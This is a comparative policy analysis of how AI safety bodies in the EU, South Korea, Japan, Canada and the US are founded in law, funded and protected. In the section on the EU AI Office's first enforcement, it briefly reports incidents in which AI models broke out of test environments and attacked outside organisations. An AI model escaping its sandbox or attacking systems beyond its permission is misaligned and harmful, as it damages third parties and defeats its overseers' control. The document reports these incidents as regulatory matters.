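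The Commission could not close ENISA or absorb it into a department without new legislation. But an agency's founding law can also threaten its survival if it contains a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless legislators renew it. The AI Office has never had an expiry date, but the EU created ENISA in 2004 for only five years. Parliament and the Council extended ENISA's mandate three times before making it permanent in 2019.

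Legislators may also find it harder to give an agency strong powers. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice restricted how much discretion European institutions could delegate to outside bodies. It has since relaxed that limit, and some EU agencies can now fine companies, but legislators still have to define such powers carefully. The Commission avoids the problem because the EU treaties make it responsible for applying EU law. Putting the Office inside the Commission made it less independent but gave its enforcement work a firm legal basis.

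### How to undo each act

Repealing the January 2024 decision would take four steps, all inside the Commission:

1. The commissioner responsible for the Office proposes a repeal.
2. Other departments, including the Commission's lawyers, check the draft.
3. The commissioners adopt it, by a majority of the 27 if they disagree.
4. The Commission publishes it.

This could take a few weeks. The Commission would probably replace the decision instead of simply repealing it, since Article 3(47) refers to it by date. A gap would cause confusion but would not free developers from supervision, because the Act's references to the Office would still mean the Commission.

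Changing the Act takes longer, and the EU has already done it once. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend the AI Act and make its rules easier to apply. The table lists each step and its date, taken mostly from the footnotes of the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Step | Who must agree | Date for the omnibus |
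|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The Commission | 19 November 2025 |
| Opinions from advisory bodies | Nobody; the opinions do not bind | January to May 2026 |
| Vote in Parliament | A majority of the votes cast | 16 June 2026 |
| Vote in the Council | At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | The presidents of both institutions | 8 July 2026 |
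| Publication | Nobody | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | Nobody | 27 July 2026 |

### The omnibus as a test of how hard repeal is

The third premise of the case for statute is that passing a second law to undo the first is hard. The omnibus is evidence against this premise, at least as a claim about speed, because it went from proposal to signature in 231 days, whereas the original Act took more than three years. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption in June 2024. The EU amended its main AI law about two years after passing it, before most of it had taken effect.

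A deadline helped the Digital Omnibus pass. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a deal expected in late April slipped because of a dispute over products that already had their own EU safety rules. As August approached, the negotiators had strong reason to compromise. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* noted that the regulation was published at the very last minute. A bill to weaken the Office would have no such deadline unless its supporters found one.

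Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the Office's expanded role among the omnibus's main changes. The Office already supervised AI systems that use a general-purpose model made by the same company. It now also supervises systems that use a model made by another company in the same corporate group, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its authority over all these systems is exclusive, except in areas such as critical infrastructure, banking, policing and the courts.

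Its supervisory powers over AI systems are also much more detailed. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can recover the cost of its investigations from companies that break the rules. If a national authority asks it to look into a system, it must respond within four months.

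These provisions give powers to "the AI Office" by name, whereas Article 88 gives them to the Commission. Naming the Office does not in itself protect it, because Parliament and the Council left Article 3(47) unchanged, so the name still means the Commission. They also left Articles 88 to 94 unchanged. As a result, the Office can enter a company's premises in Dublin to investigate a chatbot, but it has no comparable power under Articles 91 to 93 when it investigates the model behind the chatbot.

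A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. The paragraph sets no figure, but it is the closest the Act comes to protecting the Office's funding and staff.

Other changes reduced what the Office has to enforce for now. The omnibus delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for those built into regulated products. It also removed the Commission's power to make the voluntary code of practice for model makers binding across the EU. The Office thus gained authority over more systems just as some of the most demanding rules for those systems were delayed. A regulator can keep all its powers and still have less to enforce if legislators postpone or repeal its rules.

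The omnibus is only a partial test, because no institution was trying to abolish the Office. The Commission drafted the changes and gained powers from them. The Office is secure partly because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it has little reason to propose weakening itself. In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill to repeal an agency's powers. The Office's powers would be in danger if the Commission changed its mind and most governments and members of Parliament agreed. The omnibus shows that the EU could then act in less than a year.

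### The first uses of the powers

The rules for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, the Office relied on cooperation and the voluntary code, much as CAISI and AISI do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced new channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

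The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers. He described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 makes no such exception for model makers, and they can be fined for failing to comply.

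The Office did not write to every developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. Relying on existing dialogue is a sensible way to save effort, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the Office treats companies equally.

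The summer's accidents are the hardest case so far. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's report in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen told the Office's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world. The Office asked the companies, among other things,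 whether they ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then it had not announced any fines or model restrictions under these powers.

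The Act may not cover the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over an accident during an internal test. The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

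The exemption is hard to apply if a company was testing a version of a model that it also sold in the EU, but the lawyers' argument is much stronger if the model had never been released. The location of the damage may also matter, since Article 55 concerns systemic risks in the EU. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based there.

Despite this uncertainty, when the Office found a company's voluntary answers inadequate, it could ask again with the threat of a fine, which CAISI and AISI cannot do. This advantage comes from the Act's clauses on powers and would not change if the Commission moved the Office to another department.

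### Staff and independence

After the news about Anthropic's Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen wrote in reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

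Forty people can read documents and question companies, but they would struggle to evaluate several advanced models at once. In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially for cybersecurity, with the aim of having it running by 2027. The legal power to test models therefore came before the full means to use it.

The debate about the Office's independence began before the Office was set up. In June 2023 Parliament asked for an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but negotiators reduced this to a unit inside the Commission. *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024) summarises a report by the news site Euractiv that described the Office's degree of autonomy as a sensitive question within the Commission.

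The main objection is that the Office answers to politicians with other aims. DG CONNECT wants European companies to build and use more AI, and the January 2024 decision makes this part of the Office's job. The commissioners who would approve a large fine also handle trade relations with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. They might delay a justified case to avoid a trade dispute, and the Act would not require them to explain the delay.

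Defenders of the arrangement can point to competition law, which the Commission has enforced for decades without a separate agency, fining Google billions of euros. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and companies can appeal fines to the Court of Justice. An agency like ENISA would face its own political pressures, because national governments hold most of the seats on its board.

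These replies are stronger evidence that the Commission can punish a powerful company than that it will do so promptly. Judicial review mainly protects companies from excessive enforcement and does much less when the Commission never opens a case.

The scientific panel is the Act's main safeguard against that kind of silence. According to the European Commission, it has 60 independent experts, most of whom work in universities, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. The panel's rules, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, call for public declarations of interest. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

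If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Office a formal alert under Article 90, even if the commissioners do not want one. An alert makes the danger harder for the Commission to ignore. But the Commission chooses the panel's members, and it "may" use its powers after an alert, so the panel cannot force it to open a case.

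## Created first, recognised in law later: South Korea and Japan

South Korea, like the EU, set up its AI safety body before legislating. Its government opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and a month later the National Assembly passed an AI law with an article that permits the institute but does not require it. The powers the law creates over companies go to a ministry. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in 2025 that does not name the Japanese institute.

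### What the South Korean article provides

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT presented its plan for an AI safety research institute on 18 October 2024 to a government strategy committee whose 25 members included the Prime Minister, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The plan put the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The ministry held the opening ceremony on 27 November, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

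The National Assembly was already working on a general AI law. It merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, also known as the AI Framework Act, and passed it with support from both main parties on 26 December 2024, 29 days after the institute opened. According to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*, the Act includes the legal basis for operating the institute. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

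English-language accounts differ on what Article 12, which covers the institute, requires of the government. The introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the law "establishes" an institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the law calls on the science minister to set one up. A more detailed summary from Vietnam, the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), gives the wording as "may establish", which leaves the choice to the minister.

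The looser accounts are understandable. The institute was already open and the ministry wanted to keep it, so the distinction would matter only if a minister wanted to close it.

Article 12 lists six tasks for the institute:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on safety policy
- research on standards and methods for assessing safety
- research on safety technology and standardisation
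- international exchange and cooperation
- support for the safe operation of AI systems

Under the article, the government "may" fund the institute's running costs and activities. It specifies no amount, so a minister could cut the budget to almost nothing without violating it.

The Act uses firmer language elsewhere. The minister "shall" draw up a national AI plan every three years, and the Act itself established a national AI committee under the president. The National Assembly could have used the same language for the institute.

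### What changed when the law took effect

| Part of the institute | At its opening in November 2024 | Under the Act, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Decision of the government | Minister may establish it |
| Host agency | ETRI | Still ETRI, which Article 12 does not name |
| Tasks | Research and evaluation, as planned by the ministry | Six listed tasks that cover most of the same work |
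| Staff | No legal minimum | No legal minimum |
| Budget | No sum fixed in law | Government may fund it, with no sum fixed |
| Powers over companies | None | None |

The law mostly recorded what the government had already done. In April 2026 ETRI still listed the Korea AI Safety Institute as one of its divisions, alongside its research laboratories. The institute's organisation chart has three sections, for policy and international work, evaluation, and safety research, which match the three divisions in the October 2024 plan.

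Some of the Korea AI Safety Institute's work does not clearly fall under the six tasks. Its *AI Safety Policy* page lists responding to national security risks and advising on AI safety. The institute also evaluates AI systems, whereas Article 12 refers to research on how to evaluate them. There is a similar gap between NIST's statute and CAISI's work.

The ministry can reasonably argue that supporting the safe operation of AI systems includes testing them. But *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate systems after companies deploy them. That change would strengthen the legal basis for this testing without making the institute harder to close.

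Legal recognition has not brought the institute many staff. In September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, it had six technical evaluators, compared with 200 in the UK and 34 in the United States, according to *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) in the South Korean business newspaper Edaily. The three counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but that could not explain such a wide gap. The institute also had much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts, none of which is named in a statute.

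The 2027 budget was the first the ministry drew up with the Act in force. The ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won, roughly 19 million dollars, on AI safety and trust, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The safety figure covers the whole field, not just the institute. Lee Ju-hee, a member of the ruling party, challenged the minister over the gap at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, and the ministry promised to announce safety measures in December. Lee could have asked the same questions even if the institute had no basis in statute.

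The institute has already survived a change of party in government, but Article 12 does little to explain why. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government opened it in November 2024. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June. Article 12 took effect only in January 2026, and even then it would have let Lee's minister close the institute. The support from both parties that helped pass the Act is a better explanation. This is an example of the selection problem in the American survival studies.

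The Act removed any doubt about whether the government could lawfully spend money on the institute, and it gave legislators an agreed list of tasks to judge the institute against. A minister could still legally close the institute, but would have to explain, perhaps with some embarrassment, why the Act had an article about a body that no longer existed.

### How settled the law is

The National Assembly amended the Act twice before it took effect. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the second set of amendments passed on 30 December 2025 and reorganised the president's AI committee from 22 January 2026, with other changes taking effect on 21 July. The committee is now called the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy in the contents list of the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), which still includes Article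 12 on the same subject.

The committee had the stronger legal basis, because the law itself established it, yet it changed before the institute did. The government needed the National Assembly to amend that part of the law, but the president's party held a majority there. As with the EU's omnibus, the statute did little to slow a change that the people in power wanted.

The ministry can also change how the Act works without amending it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, shows that the ministry used administrative rules to move the Act's focus from people affected by AI decisions to users of AI products. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that this left the wrong companies responsible for some risks.

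The same could happen to the institute, because many of the details are in a decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. A draft of that decree included rules on designating and operating the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert. A later government could use such rules to give the institute a new host or a narrower role without amending Article 12.

### The ministry's powers

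The Act does create powers over companies. Developers who train systems using more than a set amount of computing must assess and reduce the risks, and report the results to the ministry. Under Article 40, officials who suspect a breach can inspect a company's premises, examine its records and demand data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. The ministry can then order the company to stop and correct the breach.

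A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. For a large developer, the order and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

All these powers belong to the ministry. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the same minister is responsible for enforcing the Act and operating the institute, so the two can work together. If a developer reported that its new model was safe, ministry officials could demand the underlying test results and ask the institute's evaluators to check them. The Act also has an article on delegating authority and entrusting tasks, which might let the ministry give the institute a formal role in enforcement.

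The ministry largely decides whether that happens. The institute has no claim to the work like the one the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, so a minister could assign the work to a consultancy, a university or another part of ETRI.

### Japan's institute and its AI law

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), with the cooperation of the Cabinet Office and several ministries, according to the economy ministry (METI) planning document *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025). The institute's main task is to develop standards and methods for evaluating AI safety.

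IPA is a separate legal person with functions set out in a 1970 law on information processing, and ministers cannot abolish it without going to the Diet, Japan's parliament. The law protects only IPA and not the institute it hosts, so the institute is in much the same position as CAISI inside NIST. Because several ministries are involved, the institute may be harder to close, since more officials would have to agree, but it could also lack a minister who feels responsible for defending it.

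The Diet could have strengthened this arrangement in 2025, when it passed the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technology (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*). Ten of the law's 28 articles deal with a new AI Strategic Headquarters, a committee of the whole cabinet under the Prime Minister. None mentions the AI Safety Institute. The headquarters can ask public agencies such as IPA for information and other help, so it can draw on the institute's work, but the law does not require the institute to exist or to do anything.

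Japan's law may omit the institute partly because it creates little for the institute to enforce. Park describes the law as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. An article on the institute could still have protected its existence and listed its tasks, as South Korea's does. But in September 2026 Japan's institute had more money and computing power than South Korea's, despite having no such article. This suggests that a government's interest in the work matters more to a young institute than a permissive clause does.

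### "May establish" and "shall establish"

Two invented clauses show the difference between permitting a body and requiring it:

- "The Minister may establish an AI safety institute."
- "The Minister shall establish and maintain an AI safety institute."

A new minister who wanted to save money could lawfully close the institute at once under the clause with "may", but under the clause with "shall" would have to keep an institute open or persuade the legislature to change the law. A duty that specific might also be enforceable in court. The American bills to codify CAISI use "shall".

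The word "maintain" also matters, because a minister required only to "establish" an institute could argue that the duty ended on the day it opened. A deadline is useful because without one a reluctant minister could delay.

The permissive clauses in South Korea's Act leave much to the minister. Article 11, which also uses "may", lets the minister designate an AI Policy Center to support the government's planning. The centre opened on 30 June 2026, more than five months after the Act took effect, as Kang (강, 2026) reported in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*. The safety institute had opened 14 months before the Act took effect. The two bodies have similar clauses in the same law, so the difference in timing came from the ministry's priorities.

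A permissive clause can still be useful. It is easier to pass, because it commits no future government to anything, and it lets ministers replace an institute that works badly. It also settles whether the government may pay for the work. In Britain, a "may" clause would satisfy the Treasury's 1932 convention if AISI's work ever went beyond its present legal cover, but it would not stop the next Prime Minister from closing AISI.

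## Canada: the statutory commissioner that never existed

In June 2022, Justin Trudeau's government put a bill before Parliament that provided for an AI and Data Commissioner. The bill died in January 2025, and nobody ever held the post. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which ministers had launched without a law in November 2024, continued to operate.

### What the bill would have regulated

Bill C-27 contained three acts. Two dealt with privacy, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public about it, according to University of Ottawa law professor Scassa (2023) in the article *Regulating AI in Canada*.

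AIDA covered companies that build, supply or run AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. It exempted federal government institutions, along with products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the bill left cabinet to define later by regulation. A company responsible for one would have had to reduce the risks of harm and bias, check that its measures worked, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused serious trouble. A company convicted of breaking these rules would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

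AIDA let cabinet choose when these duties would start, so a vote in Parliament alone would not have brought them into force. Scassa warned that important parts of the bill might never take effect. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, for example, included a right to sue spammers, but 12 years later the government still had not written the regulations needed for that right.

### The Commissioner's post

Section 33 would have let the minister designate a senior official of the minister's own department as Commissioner. As with South Korea's institute, the wording was "may", so the minister could have left the post empty. Parliament would have had no say in the choice, and the Commissioner would have had no fixed term.

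Section 31 of the bill let cabinet choose the responsible minister, with the Minister of Industry as the default. Under that default, the Commissioner would have worked at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which supports the country's AI industry. Cabinet could have avoided this conflict of interest by choosing another minister, such as the justice minister.

The original bill gave the Commissioner no powers of their own. It gave the enforcement powers to the minister, who could delegate any of them except the power to make regulations. The Commissioner's role was only "to assist the Minister".

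Suppose a Commissioner suspected bias in a hiring tool made by a company the department was subsidising. The Commissioner could order an audit only if the minister had delegated that power. A minister who wanted to protect the company could lawfully take the power back or give the Commissioner's job to another official.

### The fight over independence

People who disagreed about much else in AIDA agreed that this was a weakness. Scassa pointed out that the same department would promote AI, write the rules and enforce them. Andrew Clement, an academic, told a House of Commons committee that the Commissioner should be an independent officer of Parliament, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law is like a race car without an engine*. Barry Sookman, a business lawyer who thought AIDA would hold back innovation, also objected that the Commissioner would report to the minister, according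 to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*. The Dais, a Canadian think tank, asked in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* for Parliament to appoint the Commissioner and for the office to have enough resources to do its job.

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), replied for the government in a letter of 28 November 2023. He acknowledged the concern about a conflict of interest and proposed amendments to give the Commissioner a clearer role in law. The Commissioner would stay in the department, but in a centre separate from its other activities.

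*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) combines the original and amended wording in one document. The table compares the main provisions on the Commissioner.

| Matter | Original bill, June 2022 | With the amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister may designate a senior official | Unchanged |
| Fixed term | None | None |
| Demanding a company's documents | Minister | Commissioner |
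| Audits | Minister could order a company to audit itself or hire an auditor | Commissioner could also carry out the audit, enter premises and test systems |
| Sharing information with other regulators | Minister | Commissioner |
| Ordering a company to fix a breach | Minister | Minister |
| Ordering a dangerous system off the market | Minister | Minister |
| Annual report on enforcement | Not required | Commissioner must publish one |

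The biggest change concerned investigations. The minister could ask for an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse and give written reasons if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. No clause let the minister stop an audit the Commissioner wanted. The amendments also appear to delete the words that limited the Commissioner to assisting the minister.

But another new clause gave all the Commissioner's powers to the minister whenever the post was empty. The minister still did not have to fill it, so a minister who disliked the Commissioner's investigations could end the designation and take over the work. The amendments therefore protected the Commissioner's judgement only while the minister wanted a Commissioner.

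Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, told the committee that the Commissioner was still "not an independent actor", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. One advantage of the government's design was that an elected minister would have had to defend any order to withdraw a product. That is a reason to leave such orders with the minister, but it does not justify giving the investigator so little job security.

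### How the bill died and the institute carried on

The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, ten months after its introduction, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). Champagne took another seven months to send the committee the full text of his AIDA amendments. In his letter he warned that without the act, AI systems would go unregulated in Canada "for many more years".

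The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not passed die with it. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March and called an election before Parliament returned.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute did not depend on the bill. The April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million for it, and it opened inside the innovation department that November, as The Logic reported. No act names the institute. The Department of Industry Act makes the minister responsible for science and technology in general, which is enough authority to run a research programme but not to compel companies to cooperate.

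The innovation department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes how the institute works. A small office in the department handles policy and international relations, while other organisations do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit research organisation, manages grants under a funding agreement. It announced ten projects in June 2025 and two larger ones that November, including one on fake evidence in the courts. The National Research Council, a federal research agency with its own statute, runs government-directed projects. There were 13 by the time of the note, on subjects including deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

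This structure gives the institute's projects some protection that its legal basis does not, so they would be harder to end than the institute itself. A minister could close the office quickly but would still have to decide what to do about the agreements with CIFAR and the council, and the researchers could look for other funding.

### The institute and the new bills in 2026

Carney's government kept the institute and promised to expand it. The national AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for it (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). That is the same sum as in the 2024 budget, but *Canada’s AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, describes it as an investment to expand the institute, with more research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would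 carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". In October, Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security when AI minister Evan Solomon visited London, according to the innovation department's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

Solomon also gave the institute work that resembled a regulator's. CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* reported in 2026 that the institute was examining how OpenAI handles safety. The institute can ask OpenAI for documents, but OpenAI may refuse. Under the amended AIDA, the Commissioner could have ordered the company to hand over its written risk management plan, and could have tested its models if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

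No act has replaced AIDA. The strategy favoured targeted laws over a general AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. One of these, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission and put duties on social media platforms and chatbot services. Solomon promised in September that Canada's new technology regulator would have "teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Bill C-36 revives the privacy reforms but contains nothing like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The bill was still at first reading in August, according to the Parliament of Canada's records.

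If Bill C-34 passes, a statutory regulator will be able to act against the companies behind the main chatbots. But it would regulate online services, and an institute with no statutory basis would still test advanced models.

### The cost of waiting for a law

Canada spent two and a half years on a bill that died in committee, producing no Commissioner and no duties for companies. The studies of how long American agencies survive miss this kind of failure because they include only agencies that were created.

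In the earlier survival example, halving a body's 8% yearly risk of closure raised its chance of lasting ten years from 43% to 66%. Suppose a government must choose between creating a body now, at the higher risk, and waiting for a bill that would halve the risk but has a 40% chance of passing. The chance that the bill leads to a body that lasts ten years is 0.40 × 0.66, or about 26%, compared with 43% for a body created now. Waiting is better only if the bill's chance of passing is above about 65%.

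However, governments rarely have to choose between a statute and an executive decision. The EU and South Korea each set up a body by executive decision and passed a law afterwards, so work could begin while legislators were still debating. Their success also shows that Canada's delay was not inevitable, although Britain's promised AI bill has not appeared either.

The comparison also covers only whether a body exists, not what powers it has. As in Britain, ministers could not create compulsory powers without an act, so they could get AIDA's audit powers only by waiting for Parliament. A government that only wants research and voluntary testing has much less reason to wait.

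### A place in statute without independence

AIDA would have written the Commissioner into law but left the minister in control of the post. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has stronger legal protection. Both houses of Parliament must approve the appointment, the term is seven years, and the government can remove the Privacy Commissioner only for cause and at the request of both houses. Ministers could have included the same protections in AIDA.

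Such clauses protect the officeholder better than the office's responsibilities, which a later statute can reduce. Bill C-36, for example, would move private-sector privacy regulation from the Privacy Commissioner's office to a new commissioner. The Privacy Commissioner would remain just as independent but would have less to regulate.

### Would a different bill have passed?

A better-drafted bill would have saved time. The government took 17 months after its first draft to produce a full set of amendments, and the changes were so large that the committee had to reconsider how the act would work. Consulting people before June 2022 would have revealed most of the problems, since critics raised many of them within months.

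Better drafting could not have satisfied everyone. Sookman feared that AIDA would burden companies, while Tessono wanted bans on some uses of AI, like those in the EU's AI Act. Both would have welcomed an independent Commissioner, but they would still have disagreed about what it should enforce. Scassa, who wanted the government to start again, said the amendments left the bill's "overall structure and approach" in place, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*.

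Separating AIDA from the privacy reforms would have let the committee consider AIDA by itself. But the privacy reforms had already failed once without an AI act attached, when an earlier bill, C-11, died before the 2021 election. Trudeau's party also lacked a majority in the House of Commons, and a dispute over government documents blocked most of the House's business in the autumn of 2024, so a separate AI bill would probably have needed to pass the House before then.

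A separate bill that the government had consulted on properly might have achieved that, particularly if it had started from the November 2023 text. Trudeau's party won the 2025 election under Carney and could have introduced an improved AIDA with an independent Commissioner. By then, the main obstacle was the new government's decision not to have a general AI law, rather than the drafting.

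## Money: how a budget can end a body that the law still recognises

The law establishing the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, but Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 and it has had no staff since. Canada's AI and Data Commissioner, by contrast, was never established in law.

Congress created OTA by statute in October 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technology. Supporters felt that legislators were, in Representative Chuck Mosher's words, "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the president's experts. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1995 it had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

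The Republicans who took control of Congress that year had promised to cut congressional staff. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Other critics found the reports slow or biased. In June the House voted narrowly to continue the work with money from the Library of Congress, but the Senate rejected a rescue in July. The final budget law funded only the office's "orderly closure". *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, describes the saving as largely symbolic.

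Repealing OTA's statute would have taken a separate bill, which its defenders could have blocked. But OTA needed new money every year, and its opponents only had to keep that money out of a budget law that Congress had to pass anyway. The obstacles that make a statute hard to repeal also make it harder to keep a body funded, because its supporters have to overcome them every year.

The surviving law makes OTA simpler to revive, but it has not made a revival likely. Congress could reopen the office by funding it and reappointing the two boards that oversaw and advised it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final act provided nothing. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had taken over some of OTA's work. This also weakened the case for bringing OTA back. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019,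 then opened a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

Unlike CAISI, OTA worked for Congress, so when Congress lost interest, no president or department had much reason to fight for its budget.

### How Congress controls the money

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or promise money that Congress has not provided. It also generally bars them from accepting unpaid work, so staff cannot keep a programme going as volunteers. OTA had its own budget line, so Congress could close it by not funding it. CAISI is funded from NIST's research account, so to be sure of closing it, Congress would have to forbid NIST to spend money on it.

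For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million was only a maximum, NIST could have spent $2 million on CAISI and still complied with both provisions.

Those two figures come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the budget act, not from the act. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such statements do not legally bind an agency that receives a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had ended a programme for disabled children that Congress had repeatedly discussed in its reports, and the Court would not review the decision.

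Agencies still usually follow these instructions, because the same committees write the next budget. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, any item with a dollar figure in the committees' reports counts as a separate programme. The committee expects agencies in those departments to follow set procedures and give a detailed explanation when they ask to move money between programmes, which is called reprogramming.

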